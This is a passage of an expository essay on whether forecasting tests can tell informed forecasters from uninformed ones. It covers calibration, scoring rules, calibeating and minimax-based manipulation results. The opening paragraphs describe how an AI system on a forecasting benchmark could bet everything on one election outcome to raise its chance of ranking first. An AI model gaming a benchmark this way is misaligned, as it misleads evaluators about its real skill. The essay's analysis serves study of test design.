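Adding questions helps even less if they all depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how this could affect benchmarks that rank AI systems by their forecasts. Suppose a system has to answer questions in September 2024 about politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election in November. An honest system works out each probability under both results and averages the two, weighted by how likely each result is. A system can improve its chance of ranking first by assuming one result and answering every question as if that result were certain.

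A prize for the highest score can favor a guess over an honest forecast, as an example with coin flips shows. A hidden fair coin decides whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and a third honestly says one-half. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly has an expected score of −0.64 per flip, the honest forecaster −0.69 and the wrong guesser −0.87. Averaged over both possibilities, a guesser's expected score is about −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's. But over 100 flips, each guesser comes first about 48% of the time and the honest forecaster only about 4%.

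This can mislead even when nobody intends it to. If a benchmark compares many systems that lean in different directions, the top one may just have leaned the right way, in which case its score overstates its skill. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems use such a strategy, since their answers are often inconsistent with one another. Some people do use one, such as the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. He rated a set of answers by its chance of being accurate, divided by the number of competitors who had given similar ones.

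Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods, because a system that bets everything on one scenario might be lucky once but is less likely to be lucky in every period. The forecast date also has to change between periods, or the outcome of the same election would still be unknown each time.

### Hiring on one prediction

Sometimes the tester can only pass or fail the forecaster. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider a politician who is thinking of running for president and wants to hire a good election forecaster. She can watch a forecaster's predictions during the current election before deciding whether to hire him, but he knows she is watching, and he wants the job whether or not he is good.

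In the basic model, a hidden state is high or low with equal probability, and the forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. In each period he privately receives a signal about the state and makes a report. A good forecaster's signals are correct more often than a bad one's. At the end, everyone sees a high or low outcome, which may reflect the state imperfectly, and the tester decides whether to hire him. She gains 1 from hiring a good forecaster and loses 1 from hiring a bad one.

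If the employer could see the forecaster's signals herself, she would check how well they agreed with one another as well as with the outcome, because a good forecaster's signals are more consistent. But a strategic forecaster can fake consistency by repeating his first report. Deb and colleagues prove that her best rule without randomizing is to choose one period, ask him then which outcome is more likely, hire him if he is right, and ignore his reports from all other periods.

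The argument for this starts with the forecaster's final report. For each report he could make, the rule must already specify whether he gets the job after a high outcome and whether he gets it after a low one. If some report got him the job in both cases, he would choose it whatever he knew. He would have no reason to choose a report that never got him the job. His report can therefore reveal something only if he must choose between getting the job after a high outcome and getting it after a low one, which amounts to predicting the outcome. A forecaster who is 55% sure of a high outcome and one who is 95% sure make the same choice, as they did under the pass mark. Deb and colleagues extend this argument to the earlier reports.

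The timing matters because bad forecasters eventually become almost as accurate as good ones. Suppose the outcome always matches the state, and signals are correct 90% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one. After one signal, the gap in their accuracy is 30 percentage points. After three signals, their predictions are correct 97.2% and 64.8% of the time, and the gap reaches its maximum of 32.4 points. After five it falls to 30.9 points, and after 101 the bad forecaster is right about 98% of the time. Deb and colleagues compare the problem to setting the time limit for an exam with one hard true-false question, where everybody guesses if the limit is too short and everybody gets it right if it is too long.

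Even the best timing separates the two types only weakly. In this example, asking after three signals raises the share of good forecasters among those the tester hires from 50% to 60%. To decide when to ask, she also needs to know roughly how quickly each type learns, although small errors in her estimates do little harm.

The result holds for many kinds of forecaster and signal, but it needs an outcome with only two possible values, a hiring rule without chance and no payments. Relaxing any of these can help the tester:

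- **Chance.** She can let the forecaster predict after two signals and get the job for certain if he is right, or wait for a third and get it with probability 5/6 if he is right. A good forecaster is more likely to have two matching signals and so to answer early. In the example, this widens the gap from 32.4 to 34.5 points.
- **Payments.** She can require anyone who claims to be good to bet on his first signal, winning 1 if it is correct and losing 9 if it is not. A good forecaster breaks even on average, while a bad one expects to lose 3 and stays away if the job is worth less than that to him.
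- **More outcomes.** With three possible outcomes, she may do better by asking him to rule one out early and choose between the other two later. This works if good forecasters quickly learn what will not happen and bad ones do not.

The politician does not have to commit to the single-prediction rule in advance. If the forecaster expects her to ignore all but one of his reports, he has no reason to put information into the others, and she then has no reason to read them. Commitment does matter when a bad candidate can manufacture good evidence at a cost. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study this problem for workers on probation. An employer who cannot commit to a test in advance generally looks only for successes, which lead to hiring, or only for failures, which lead to dismissal, and she tests less intensively over time. If she could commit, she would keep the test constant,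 even once she was almost certain whether the worker was good or bad.

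## How can someone who knows nothing pass a calibration test?

A tester with a long record of forecasts can check whether the stated probabilities match how often the events happened, without using scores or prizes. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time in the long run.

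To run the test, the tester groups the days by the probability the forecaster stated. For each stated probability *d*, she counts the days *n*(*d*) with that forecast and works out *ā*(*d*), the share of them that were rainy. After *T* days, the calibration error is

*K* = Σ (*n*(*d*)/*T*) × |*ā*(*d*) − *d*|,

where the sum runs over all the probabilities he used. He passes if *K* is within a margin that she announced in advance. Suppose he said 20% on 60 days, of which 15 were rainy, and 70% on 40 days, of which 24 were rainy. The groups are off by 5 and 10 percentage points, so *K* is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, and he passes if the margin is 0.1. The forecasts have to repeat for this to work, so the tester usually makes him round them.

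Some real forecasters fail the calibration test. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists assigned a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, and the pessimists assigned 70% to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time.

An informed forecaster passes in the long run. Dawid proved that a Bayesian whose probabilities are consistent with one another expects to be well calibrated, and he is right if his beliefs match the true law. Each day, the outcome differs from its true conditional probability by an amount that averages zero given everything that came before, so the differences tend to cancel out. Over 100 days with a correct forecast of 70%, the number of rainy days typically differs from 70 by about 4.6. Over 10,000 such days, it typically differs from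 7,000 by about 46, which is less than half a percentage point. This works even if the days are not independent and the tester has no theory of the weather.

The tester has to wait many days before judging the forecasts. After one day, an honest forecast of 80% is off by either 20 or 80 points, so a test with a margin of 10 points would reject it whatever the weather.

### Why the forecaster has to randomize

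To find out what a forecaster can achieve without knowledge, the papers use an imagined opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather to make him fail. If his forecasting rule involves no randomness, Nature can work out each forecast in advance and make the day rainy if the forecast is below 50% and dry otherwise. Among days with the same forecast, the actual frequency of rain then differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

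For example, suppose his forecast is always the share of past days that were rainy, starting at 50%. The first day is dry, so he says 0% for the second, and it rains. He then says 50% for the third day, which is dry, and 33% for the fourth, which is rainy. The weather keeps alternating, with a dry day after every 50% forecast and a rainy day after every lower one. Oakes (1985) gives a version in which Nature chooses only the probability of rain, not the outcome. Whenever the forecast is *a*, it rains with some other probability *f*(*a*), so the frequency of rain on those days approaches *f*(*a*) instead of *a*.

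Randomizing removes this advantage, because Nature has to choose the weather before it knows which forecast the lottery will produce. Pomatto presents a simple procedure that uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%, and aims to get each within 25 points. The forecaster keeps two running counts. The *excess* is the number of rainy days among those with a 25% forecast, minus half the number of such days. The *shortfall* is half the number of days with a 75% forecast, minus the number of those that were rainy. If the shortfall is zero or less, he says 75%. Otherwise, if the excess is zero or less, he says 25%. If both are positive, he says 25% with probability

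shortfall / (excess + shortfall),

and 75% the rest of the time.

Suppose it has rained on six of the ten days with a 25% forecast and on three of the ten with a 75% forecast. Compared with half the days in each group, that is an excess of 1 in the first and a shortfall of 2 in the second, so the forecaster says 25% with probability two-thirds and 75% otherwise. Rain would raise the excess by a half if he says 25% and lower the shortfall by a half if he says 75%. A dry day would do the opposite. The squares of the excess and shortfall now add up to 5, and after the next day they will add up to 5.25 on average whether or not it rains, so Nature gains nothing by choosing rain over a dry day or the reverse.

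If we include only positive counts, the sum of their squares therefore grows by at most a quarter per day on average. After 10,000 days the sum averages at most 2,500, so neither count is typically much above 50, or half a percent of the days. The forecaster has done this only by keeping track of his own errors, without learning anything about what causes rain.

### Hart's proof

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who picks his forecasts by a suitable lottery will, with probability one, be calibrated in the long run to any desired precision, whatever the weather does. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), the result was so unexpected that several journals rejected it without review because it "cannot be true". The technical report dates from 1991.

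Hart found a short proof in 1995 that starts by turning the test into a finite game. The game lasts *T* days, and the forecaster may use only *N* evenly spaced probabilities. If *N* is 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each day the forecaster chooses a forecast and Nature chooses rain or no rain, and both remember all earlier choices. The forecaster tries to make the calibration error *K* small at the end, and Nature tries to make it large. Because there are finitely many days and choices, each player has finitely many deterministic strategies. A *mixed strategy* picks one of these at random, with fixed probabilities.

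Now suppose that the forecaster knew Nature's mixed strategy, though not how its lottery would turn out. After any history, he could calculate the probability of rain and announce the nearest of his *N* numbers. His calibration error would then have two sources:

- **Rounding.** Each forecast is within 1/(2*N*) of the true probability, so rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to *K*.
- **Chance.** In a group of *n* days, the number of rainy days differs from the sum of their probabilities by at most ½√*n* on average. Adding this up over *N* groups gives the largest total when the groups are equal in size. Divided by *T*, that total is ½√(*N*/*T*).

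If *T* is at least *N*³, the chance error is also at most 1/(2*N*), and the expected value of *K* is at most 1/*N*.

So far, the forecaster needs to know what Nature is doing. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 removes this requirement. In a finite game with mixed strategies, if for each of Nature's strategies the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error to at most 1/*N*, he also has a single mixed strategy that does so against all of them. This works because both sides may randomize and the reply requires knowing only the odds Nature uses. Without these conditions, a single strategy that works against everything may not exist. For example, a player who has to match another's coin can always win if he sees the coin first, but no fixed choice always wins.

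Foster and Vohra (2011) explain why Nature cannot defeat the forecaster by randomizing. Any lottery over probability laws is itself a probability law, so a forecaster who was told Nature's mixed strategy, whatever it was, could announce the probabilities it implied and be calibrated.

### What the proof guarantees

With ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.01 by this method takes 100 possible forecasts and a million days. The probability that the error reaches 0.1 is then at most 10%, since otherwise the average would be above 0.01. A test that passes anyone with an error below 0.1 would therefore pass the uninformed forecaster at least nine times in ten, whatever the weather turns out to be.

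The proof gives the same bound for the uninformed forecaster as for one who knows Nature's strategy and rounds the forecasts. Hart shows that *N*³ is the right order of magnitude even for the informed forecaster when the chance of rain varies evenly between 0% and 100%. Requiring a longer record or a narrower margin therefore doesn't distinguish the two forecasters.

Under Hart's bound, the error shrinks like *T* to the power −1/3. An uninformed forecaster may be able to do somewhat better, but Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no procedure can guarantee a rate faster than about *T* to the power −0.472. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes finding the best rate as an active area of research. Hart's proof shows only that a strategy exists, but other researchers have since found explicit procedures, including the one with two forecasts.

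The tester can make the test harder by also checking calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and two rainy days, and the forecaster always says 50%. He is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so he fails a check restricted to days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra (2011) call such a selection a *checking rule*. It may depend on the past weather and the current forecast.

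Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that adding such rules does not solve the problem, because an uninformed forecaster can pass any countable list of them, even one that includes every rule a computer program can carry out. He is guaranteed to pass only in the long run, though, and may fail many of the checks for a long time first. Sandroni used an exchange of order like Hart's to extend the impossibility result to every finite test that accepts the truth.

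### Calibration and refinement

Calibration would be a poor measure of knowledge even if forecasters weren't strategic. In the table, rainy and dry days alternate. The first two forecasters come from an example in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022), and the third comes from Hart's lecture slides of the same name (2024). The scores are for the six days shown, and lower is better.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
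|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | | | |
| Sharp | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mislabelled | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The sharp forecaster and the constant forecaster are both perfectly calibrated, although the sharp one predicts every day correctly and the constant one gives the same forecast every day. Like the sharp forecaster, the mislabelled one separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but he gives them the wrong probabilities. A strict calibration test would reject him and pass the constant forecaster, who is less useful.

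The Brier score ranks the three sensibly because it measures two things at once. Take all the days with forecast *d*, and let *ā* be the share of them that were rainy. Their average squared error is

*ā*(1 − *ā*) + (*d* − *ā*)².

This is the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. The average of the first term over all days is the *refinement score*, which measures how mixed the weather is within each group. The average of the second term is the *calibration score*, a squared version of *K* that is zero exactly when *K* is. The two scores add up to the Brier score.

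Changing the numbers attached to the groups changes the calibration score but not the refinement score, as long as different groups keep different numbers. Foster and Hart therefore see expertise in how a forecaster sorts days into groups. In one of their examples, rain nearly always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who notices this can separate days when rain has a 90% chance of continuing from days when it has a 90% chance of stopping. Each of these groups has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a group in which half the days are rainy.

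Refinement alone can't serve as a test. A forecaster who never repeats a number puts every day in its own group, so his refinement score is a perfect zero and his calibration score equals his whole Brier score. Foster and Hart conclude that a tester should use the Brier score to look for expertise. The Brier score keeps the constant forecaster from looking as good as the sharp one, but a poor score can still come from hard questions instead of ignorance.

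Calibration is still useful to someone who acts on the forecasts. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain means a loss of 0.9, so carrying it is best when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, a person who knows nothing else can apply that rule to them as if they were the true probabilities. Better-refined forecasts would reduce the person's losses further.

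### Beating a forecaster with his own forecasts

An expert who ran one of the procedures for guaranteed calibration would have to ignore what he knew about the weather. Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. He can do this easily after the fact by replacing each stated probability with how often it rained on the days he stated it. If it rained on 40% of the days when he forecast 70%, he changes those forecasts to 40%. The days stay grouped as before, and his Brier score falls by his old calibration score.

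They show that someone can do nearly as well while the forecasts are still coming in, and call this *calibeating*. Each day, a second forecaster sees the expert's forecast and announces how often it rained on previous days when the expert said the same thing. If the expert is the mislabelled forecaster in the table, the second forecaster might say 50% on each of the first two days, when he has no past cases to use. After that, he says 100% whenever the expert says 80%, and 0% whenever the expert says 40%. After 100 days, his Brier score is 0.005 and the expert's is 0.10.

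In general, after *T* days his Brier score exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most (*m*/*T*)(ln(*T*/*m*) + 1), where *m* is the number of different forecasts the expert has used. For ten different forecasts, this bound is about 0.056 after 1,000 days and 0.008 after 10,000. The extra error is small because using the past average on the *i*th day of a group, instead of the group's final average, adds only 1/*i* of that day's error, and the sum of these fractions grows slowly. The guarantee holds for any weather and any expert, even if both are chosen together to defeat him.

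A tester who lets one forecaster see another's reports should therefore not take a better Brier score as a sign of independent knowledge. The second forecaster doesn't need to know any meteorology, and his method would work even if the expert only called days "red" or "nice" instead of giving numbers. This method resembles the copying that platforms reward, except that the copier also corrects what he copies.

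The second forecaster's own reports may be miscalibrated, so a third could calibeat him. Foster and Hart avoid this with a randomized procedure that calibeats the expert and is itself calibrated, up to a small rounding error. They also extend the method to several experts by grouping days by the full set of the experts' forecasts.

These results depend partly on the choice of score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that calibrated forecasts remain calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, a class that excludes the logarithmic rule, but that calibeating under one rule does not guarantee calibeating under another. The paper gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score, another proper rule. So which of two calibrated forecasters has sorted the days better can depend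 on the rule. A stronger method, which groups days by both forecasters' reports together, achieves calibeating under all the bounded proper rules.

### Informed experts who stay calibrated

A calibrated record also does not show that an informed expert has reported what he knows. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who cares what a decision maker does with his forecasts. The decision maker checks his calibration every period. She takes his forecasts at face value while he passes, and he suffers a penalty whenever he fails.

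In their example, each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 80%. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. He could instead forecast only 60% or 40%. When the true chance is 80%, he says 60% two times in three and 40% otherwise, and he does the reverse when the true chance is 20%. It then rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, because two-thirds of them had an 80% chance and one-third had a 20% chance. He passes the test while withholding information. He would fail if he said 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%, since it would rain on only 80% of the days with a 100% forecast.

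Jain and Perchet prove that this pattern holds generally when the process is stable over time. A calibrated expert can blend his honest forecasts into vaguer ones with the correct averages, but he cannot make them sharper. If the penalty is large enough, his best long-run payoff is what the best such blend gives him.

An analyst paid by commission can earn more by blending days with different true chances into one forecast. Suppose a market rises or falls each day and has an 80% chance of rising after a rise and a 20% chance after a fall. A client buys whenever the analyst's forecast chance of a rise is at least 60%, and he earns 1 each time she buys. If he forecasts honestly, she buys on half the days. Suppose he instead says 60% on all the days when the true chance is 80% and on half the days when it is 20%. On the remaining days he says 20%. The market still rises, on average, on 60% of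 the days when he says 60%, but the client now buys on 75% of all days. On a third of the days she buys, the market has only a 20% chance of rising.

An uninformed analyst can also stay approximately calibrated, but the payoff Jain and Perchet guarantee him is lower. If the market follows an unknown pattern of this kind, he can secure roughly what he would earn by always announcing the long-run average. Here the average is 50%, and the client never buys at that forecast, so the uninformed analyst's guaranteed payoff is zero, while the informed analyst can earn 0.75. In other examples, the guarantee can be even lower if Nature chooses the market's movements to hurt him. The gap between the two payoffs is a benchmark for the value of information, but it compares the informed analyst's best payoff with the uninformed analyst's guaranteed minimum. An uninformed analyst who watched this market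 for long enough could notice the pattern and earn more.

The payoff gap does not help the tester identify who is informed, because both analysts pass. The informed analyst earns more partly because he knows which days to misrepresent. Jain and Perchet leave open which other tests would make honesty his best choice.

Replacing the test with learning from experience can leave the decision maker worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a decision maker who responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after that forecast so far. In their example, the expert says "low" on days when the event has a 20% chance and "high" on days when it has an 80% chance, then swaps the two words halfway through the game. The decision maker's responses adjust slowly to the mixed record, and the expert's payoff averages about 2.55 per period, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test. The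 swap would fail that test, because the event's overall frequency after "low" rises from 20% towards 50%.

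## Can any test with a deadline reject an uninformed forecaster?

An uninformed forecaster can also pass tests other than calibration tests. One is the *likelihood-ratio test* in Pomatto's earlier example, where the forecaster has to beat a benchmark law. With ten yes/no questions and a fair-coin benchmark, an uninformed forecaster can rule out one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random and spread the probability evenly over the rest. He then passes with probability 1,023/1,024. An expert who knows and reports that each event independently has a 60% chance passes only if at least six of the ten happen, which has a probability of about 63%.

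The tester can protect experts by being more lenient. Suppose she rejects a forecaster only if the benchmark gave the actual sequence of answers at least 20 times the probability he did. If his law is true, he passes with probability at least 95%, because each sequence on which he fails has at most 1/20 of the probability the benchmark gives it, and the benchmark's probabilities add up to at most 1. But an uninformed forecaster can always pass by reporting the benchmark itself.

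A tougher test can reject any law a forecaster reports. For each law, the tester ranks the 1,024 sequences from least to most likely. Starting with the least likely, she marks as many as she can without their total probability exceeding 5%, and she rejects the law if a marked sequence occurs. She can always mark at least one, because the least likely sequence has a probability of at most 1/1,024. So a forecaster who always reports the same law will be rejected on at least one sequence.

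The forecaster can still pass at least 95% of the time by choosing among 20 laws at random. He divides 1,020 of the sequences into 20 groups of 51 and constructs one law for each group. Each law is almost the same as ten fair coin tosses, but makes each sequence in its group 0.1% less likely than the sequences outside it. The tester then marks the 51 sequences in that group, since their total probability is just under 5% and adding another sequence would bring it above 5%. Each sequence belongs to at most one group, so the forecaster fails with probability at most 1/20, whichever sequence occurs.

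An expert who knew that the events were ten fair coin tosses would do no better, because the tester would mark 51 sequences for his law too. A longer record doesn't help the tester. With 100 questions the groups are larger, but the forecaster still needs only 20 of them. With four questions or fewer, he can report fair coin tosses without using a lottery. Each sequence then has a probability of at least 6.25% under his report, so a test that rejects true laws at most 5% of the time can never reject it.

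### A guarantee up to any date

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an uninformed forecaster can choose forecasts by lottery and pass, with high probability, any prequential test that accepts the truth and reaches its verdict by a fixed date. Prequential tests don't use the forecasts that would have been made after outcomes that never occurred. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that do.

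Their theorem also applies to tests without a deadline. Suppose a test accepts the truth with probability 1 − ε, whatever the true law. Then for any date *m* and any δ > 0, an uninformed forecaster has a lottery over laws that avoids rejection up to date *m* with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever the data.

The forecaster has to choose the date before he draws his law, and the law may fail after that date, so unlimited data could still help the tester. But he can choose any date, however distant. Someone who makes daily forecasts and plans to retire in 30 years can use a lottery that covers all of the roughly 11,000 days until then.

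The guarantee depends on how often the tester is willing to reject an expert. If she accepts a 40% risk of rejecting one, the theorem guarantees an uninformed forecaster only about a 60% chance of passing, but the test guarantees an expert only a 60% chance too.

### How the proof works

The proof resembles Hart's proof for calibration, with the tester's verdict in place of the calibration error.

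1. Fix a date *m* and cut the test off there. The shortened test rejects a law only if the original test has already rejected it by date *m*, whatever might happen later. It never rejects a law that the original test would pass, so it accepts the truth at least as often.
2. Set up a game in which Nature picks a sequence of *m* outcomes and the forecaster picks a law. The forecaster gets 1 if his law passes the shortened test on that sequence and 0 if it does not. Both players may randomize.
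3. Suppose the forecaster knew the odds in Nature's lottery. A lottery over sequences is itself a law, so he could report that law. The test accepts the truth, so he would pass with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. As in Hart's proof, the minimax theorem then gives him a single lottery over laws that does as well against all of Nature's lotteries. Nature's options include picking one particular sequence for certain, so his lottery passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence.

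Von Neumann's version of the minimax theorem requires each player to have finitely many options, but there are infinitely many laws. A fixed deadline solves this problem because it leaves only finitely many sets of sequences. Two laws that pass on the same sequences are equivalent for the forecaster, so he needs only one law for each set.

A finite test's deadline can also differ from law to law. For example, a forecaster might announce that it will rain every day from day *k* onwards, and the tester might wait until day *k* to judge him. Since *k* can be any number, no single deadline covers every law. Olszewski and Sandroni handle such tests in *A nonmanipulable test* with Ky Fan's more general minimax theorem of 1953. That theorem applies even when the players have infinitely many options, but the forecaster may only be able to get arbitrarily close to 1 − ε without reaching it. The small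 δ in the theorem allows for this.

Fan's theorem has a continuity condition: a slight change in Nature's law must not cause a sudden drop in the chance that a given report passes. Finite tests satisfy this condition because they settle the verdict on each report in a finite number of days. The report's chance of passing therefore depends only on the probabilities of what happens in those days, and a slight change in the law changes those probabilities only slightly.

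A test without a deadline can break this condition. Suppose a forecaster reports that it will rain every day forever, and the tester passes him only if it does. He is certain to pass if Nature makes it rain every day, but certain to fail if Nature makes it rain for a million days and then stay dry, although the two laws agree for the first million days. His chance of passing drops from one to zero however long Nature waits before the dry spell. Olszewski and Sandroni identify this as the step where the argument fails for tests that can reject a law after finitely many days but need forever to accept it.

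### Passing without being accurate

The theorem doesn't show that the uninformed forecaster's probabilities are accurate or useful. As Olszewski and Sandroni note, his forecasts may stay far from those of the true law. They have the properties that the test checks but may lack others that correct forecasts would have. In the example with ten questions, all 20 laws give each event a chance of almost exactly 50%. If each event really has a 90% chance, an informed forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.09 and the uninformed one gets about 0.25, but each passes the test with probability at least 95%.

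Despite this difference, a tester who knows nothing about the process cannot tell what score to set as the pass mark. Foster and Vohra make this point about the logarithmic rule. An expert who knows that the chance of rain is 70% every day expects a score of −0.61 per day, while one who knows that it is 50% expects −0.69. A pass mark of −0.65 would eventually reject the second expert, even though that expert's forecasts are perfect.

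The tester could instead check whether the forecaster's score matches what his own probabilities imply. But a forecaster who says 50% every day scores −0.69 whatever the outcome, which is what his forecasts imply, so he always passes. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but not for checking one forecaster against an unknown law.

The theorem implies that a forecaster can give his forecasts a property such as calibration without knowing the true law. This is good news for him if he only wants his forecasts to have that property. But it also means the test is nearly useless to a tester who wants to find out whether he knows more than she does, because she can predict the verdict before seeing any data.

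The theorem also assumes that the forecaster may report any law and may choose it at random. If the tester can rule some laws out, as in the earlier example where the chance of rain is either 90% or 10%, the forecaster's guarantee may be much lower. A ban on randomizing would be hard to enforce, since the tester sees only the reported law.

### Keeping the test secret

The forecaster also has to know something about the test, because a lottery designed for one test may fail another. Suppose the tester changes the ranking test so that it rejects any nearly fair law when at most one or at least nine of the ten events happen. There are 22 such sequences, with a total probability of about 2.1% under fair coin tosses, so the new test still accepts the truth. But the 20 laws now all fail on the same sequences, so if nine events happen, the forecaster fails whichever law he drew.

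Keeping the test secret doesn't hurt an informed forecaster if he trusts the tester to choose a test that accepts the truth. He can report the law he knows, since it will probably pass any such test.

However, keeping the test secret does not help the tester if the forecaster knows the odds of each test being chosen. Foster and Vohra point out that drawing a test at random from a known list amounts to using a single known test. If the tests on the list accept the truth, so does the random draw. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a forecaster who correctly anticipates these odds can again pass with probability close to 1 − ε on every sequence.

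For example, suppose the tester secretly draws one of the 20 groups of sequences and rejects a report of ten fair coin tosses if the answers fall in that group. Whichever group she draws, the report fails on that group's 51 sequences. But whatever sequence occurs, the chance that she drew its group is at most 1/20, so a forecaster who reports ten fair coin tosses passes with probability at least 95%.

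Olszewski and Sandroni find a similar pattern in a family of randomized likelihood-ratio tests that use unlimited data. Almost every test the tester might draw has many sequences on which the forecaster is nearly certain to fail. Yet for any given sequence, he can make it unlikely that she draws a test that rejects him. They acknowledge that the two results can be interpreted in different ways, but they give more weight to the forecaster's success. He knows the odds of her draw and of his own, and lacks odds only for the data. Even a forecaster who judges the test by the worst possible data would therefore agree to take it. This reasoning fits most real data, which, like the weather, cannot respond to the tester's secret choice.

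The forecaster and the tester may not know each other's odds. Olszewski and Sandroni study this case as a game in which the tester picks a test and the forecaster picks a lottery at the same time. In the earlier two-day example, a forecaster who anticipates the test passes with probability of almost 3/8 in the worst case, while a tester who anticipates the lottery can hold that probability to 1/4. In an equilibrium, each would be making the best reply to the other, so the probability of passing would have to be nearly 3/8 or higher, yet no higher than 1/4. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if the tester can randomize.

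So secrecy can help the tester, but she can't rely on it. Secrecy also prevents her from publishing her rule in advance, as a contract or a public competition would normally require. If she judges many forecasters, the later ones may learn how she chooses.

### Limits on computation

The minimax theorem shows that a suitable lottery exists, but it doesn't give a quick way to find one. Even with ten questions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of sequences on which a law might pass, a number with 309 digits. The 20 laws above were easy to find only because the ranking test is simple.

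Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that a tester can defeat an uninformed forecaster who has less computing time than she does. Suppose he forecasts with a program that does not randomize and that she can run herself. For each day, she chooses an outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most 50%. Over ten days, these outcomes form a sequence to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/1,024. Her test rejects a forecaster if this sequence occurs and he gave it a probability below 5%, and passes him otherwise. An informed forecaster gives the sequence a probability below 5% only if its true probability is below 5%, so he has less than a 5% chance of failing. The program fails whenever the sequence occurs.

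Fortnow and Vohra build a test by dealing with the programs in turn. Once the record is long enough, the test defeats every program that runs within a given time limit. They also outline how to extend the test to programs that randomize.

They then construct a quick test that would be hard for an uninformed forecaster to pass, even with far more computing time than the tester. It treats the outcomes as a code for a whole number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. For example, the data might encode 8,051 and then its prime factors, 83 and 97. The test rejects a forecaster only if the listed factors are correct and he gave them a probability below 5% after seeing the number. Each number has only one correct list of prime factors, so an informed forecaster again fails less than 5% of the time.

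To be sure of passing, an uninformed forecaster would have to give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 5%. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing guesses from his forecasts and checking each by multiplication, which would take about 20 tries on average. No fast method for factoring large numbers is known, and many encryption systems depend on factoring being slow. Another of Fortnow and Vohra's tests requires the forecaster to solve problems that researchers believe are even harder. Fortnow and Vohra suggest that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting programs.

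This conclusion seems too strong, because the factoring test can reject someone only if the data contain a correctly factored number. Ordinary weather records would almost never contain one, and without one the test passes everybody. The tests that people use are often easy to manipulate. For example, to pass a calibration test with two allowed forecasts, a forecaster only needs to keep two running counts.

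The factoring test also assumes that an informed forecaster can calculate every probability his law implies. Fortnow and Vohra consider a process that picks two large primes at random and outputs their product, followed by the primes themselves. Once the product appears, the correct forecast gives its true factors a probability of 100%. An expert who knew only how the process works would have to factor the number to make that forecast, just as an uninformed forecaster would.

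The tester's advantage can disappear if Nature's computing power is limited too. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, consider algorithms that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. If Nature generates the data with such an algorithm, an uninformed forecaster can use another to pass any polynomial-time test that accepts the truth. He may need more time than the tester, which would explain why Fortnow and Vohra's tester can still defeat a forecaster with a fixed time limit.

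Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, remove the limit on the forecaster's computing time and drop the deadline. Their tester may reject a forecaster at any point but never has to declare that he has passed. They construct such a test that a computer can carry out and that no computer program can manipulate, however long the program runs. The test accepts the truth as long as the true law's daily probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. Manipulating it would require an ability that no program has, such as telling, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

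A deadline removes this protection. If a computer can run the test using only the forecasts and outcomes up to the deadline, the forecaster's program can try lotteries one by one and check each against every possible sequence. The search may take far longer than he has, but Sandroni's theorem implies it will eventually find a lottery that works.

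## Does unlimited data help?

Unlimited data helps a tester only if the forecaster must commit at the start to a probability law for the entire future. She can then use a test that no random choice of law is guaranteed to pass. If he instead announces one probability each day, he can pass any test she could realistically use even if he is uninformed, as long as the test accepts true forecasts.

### One forecast a day

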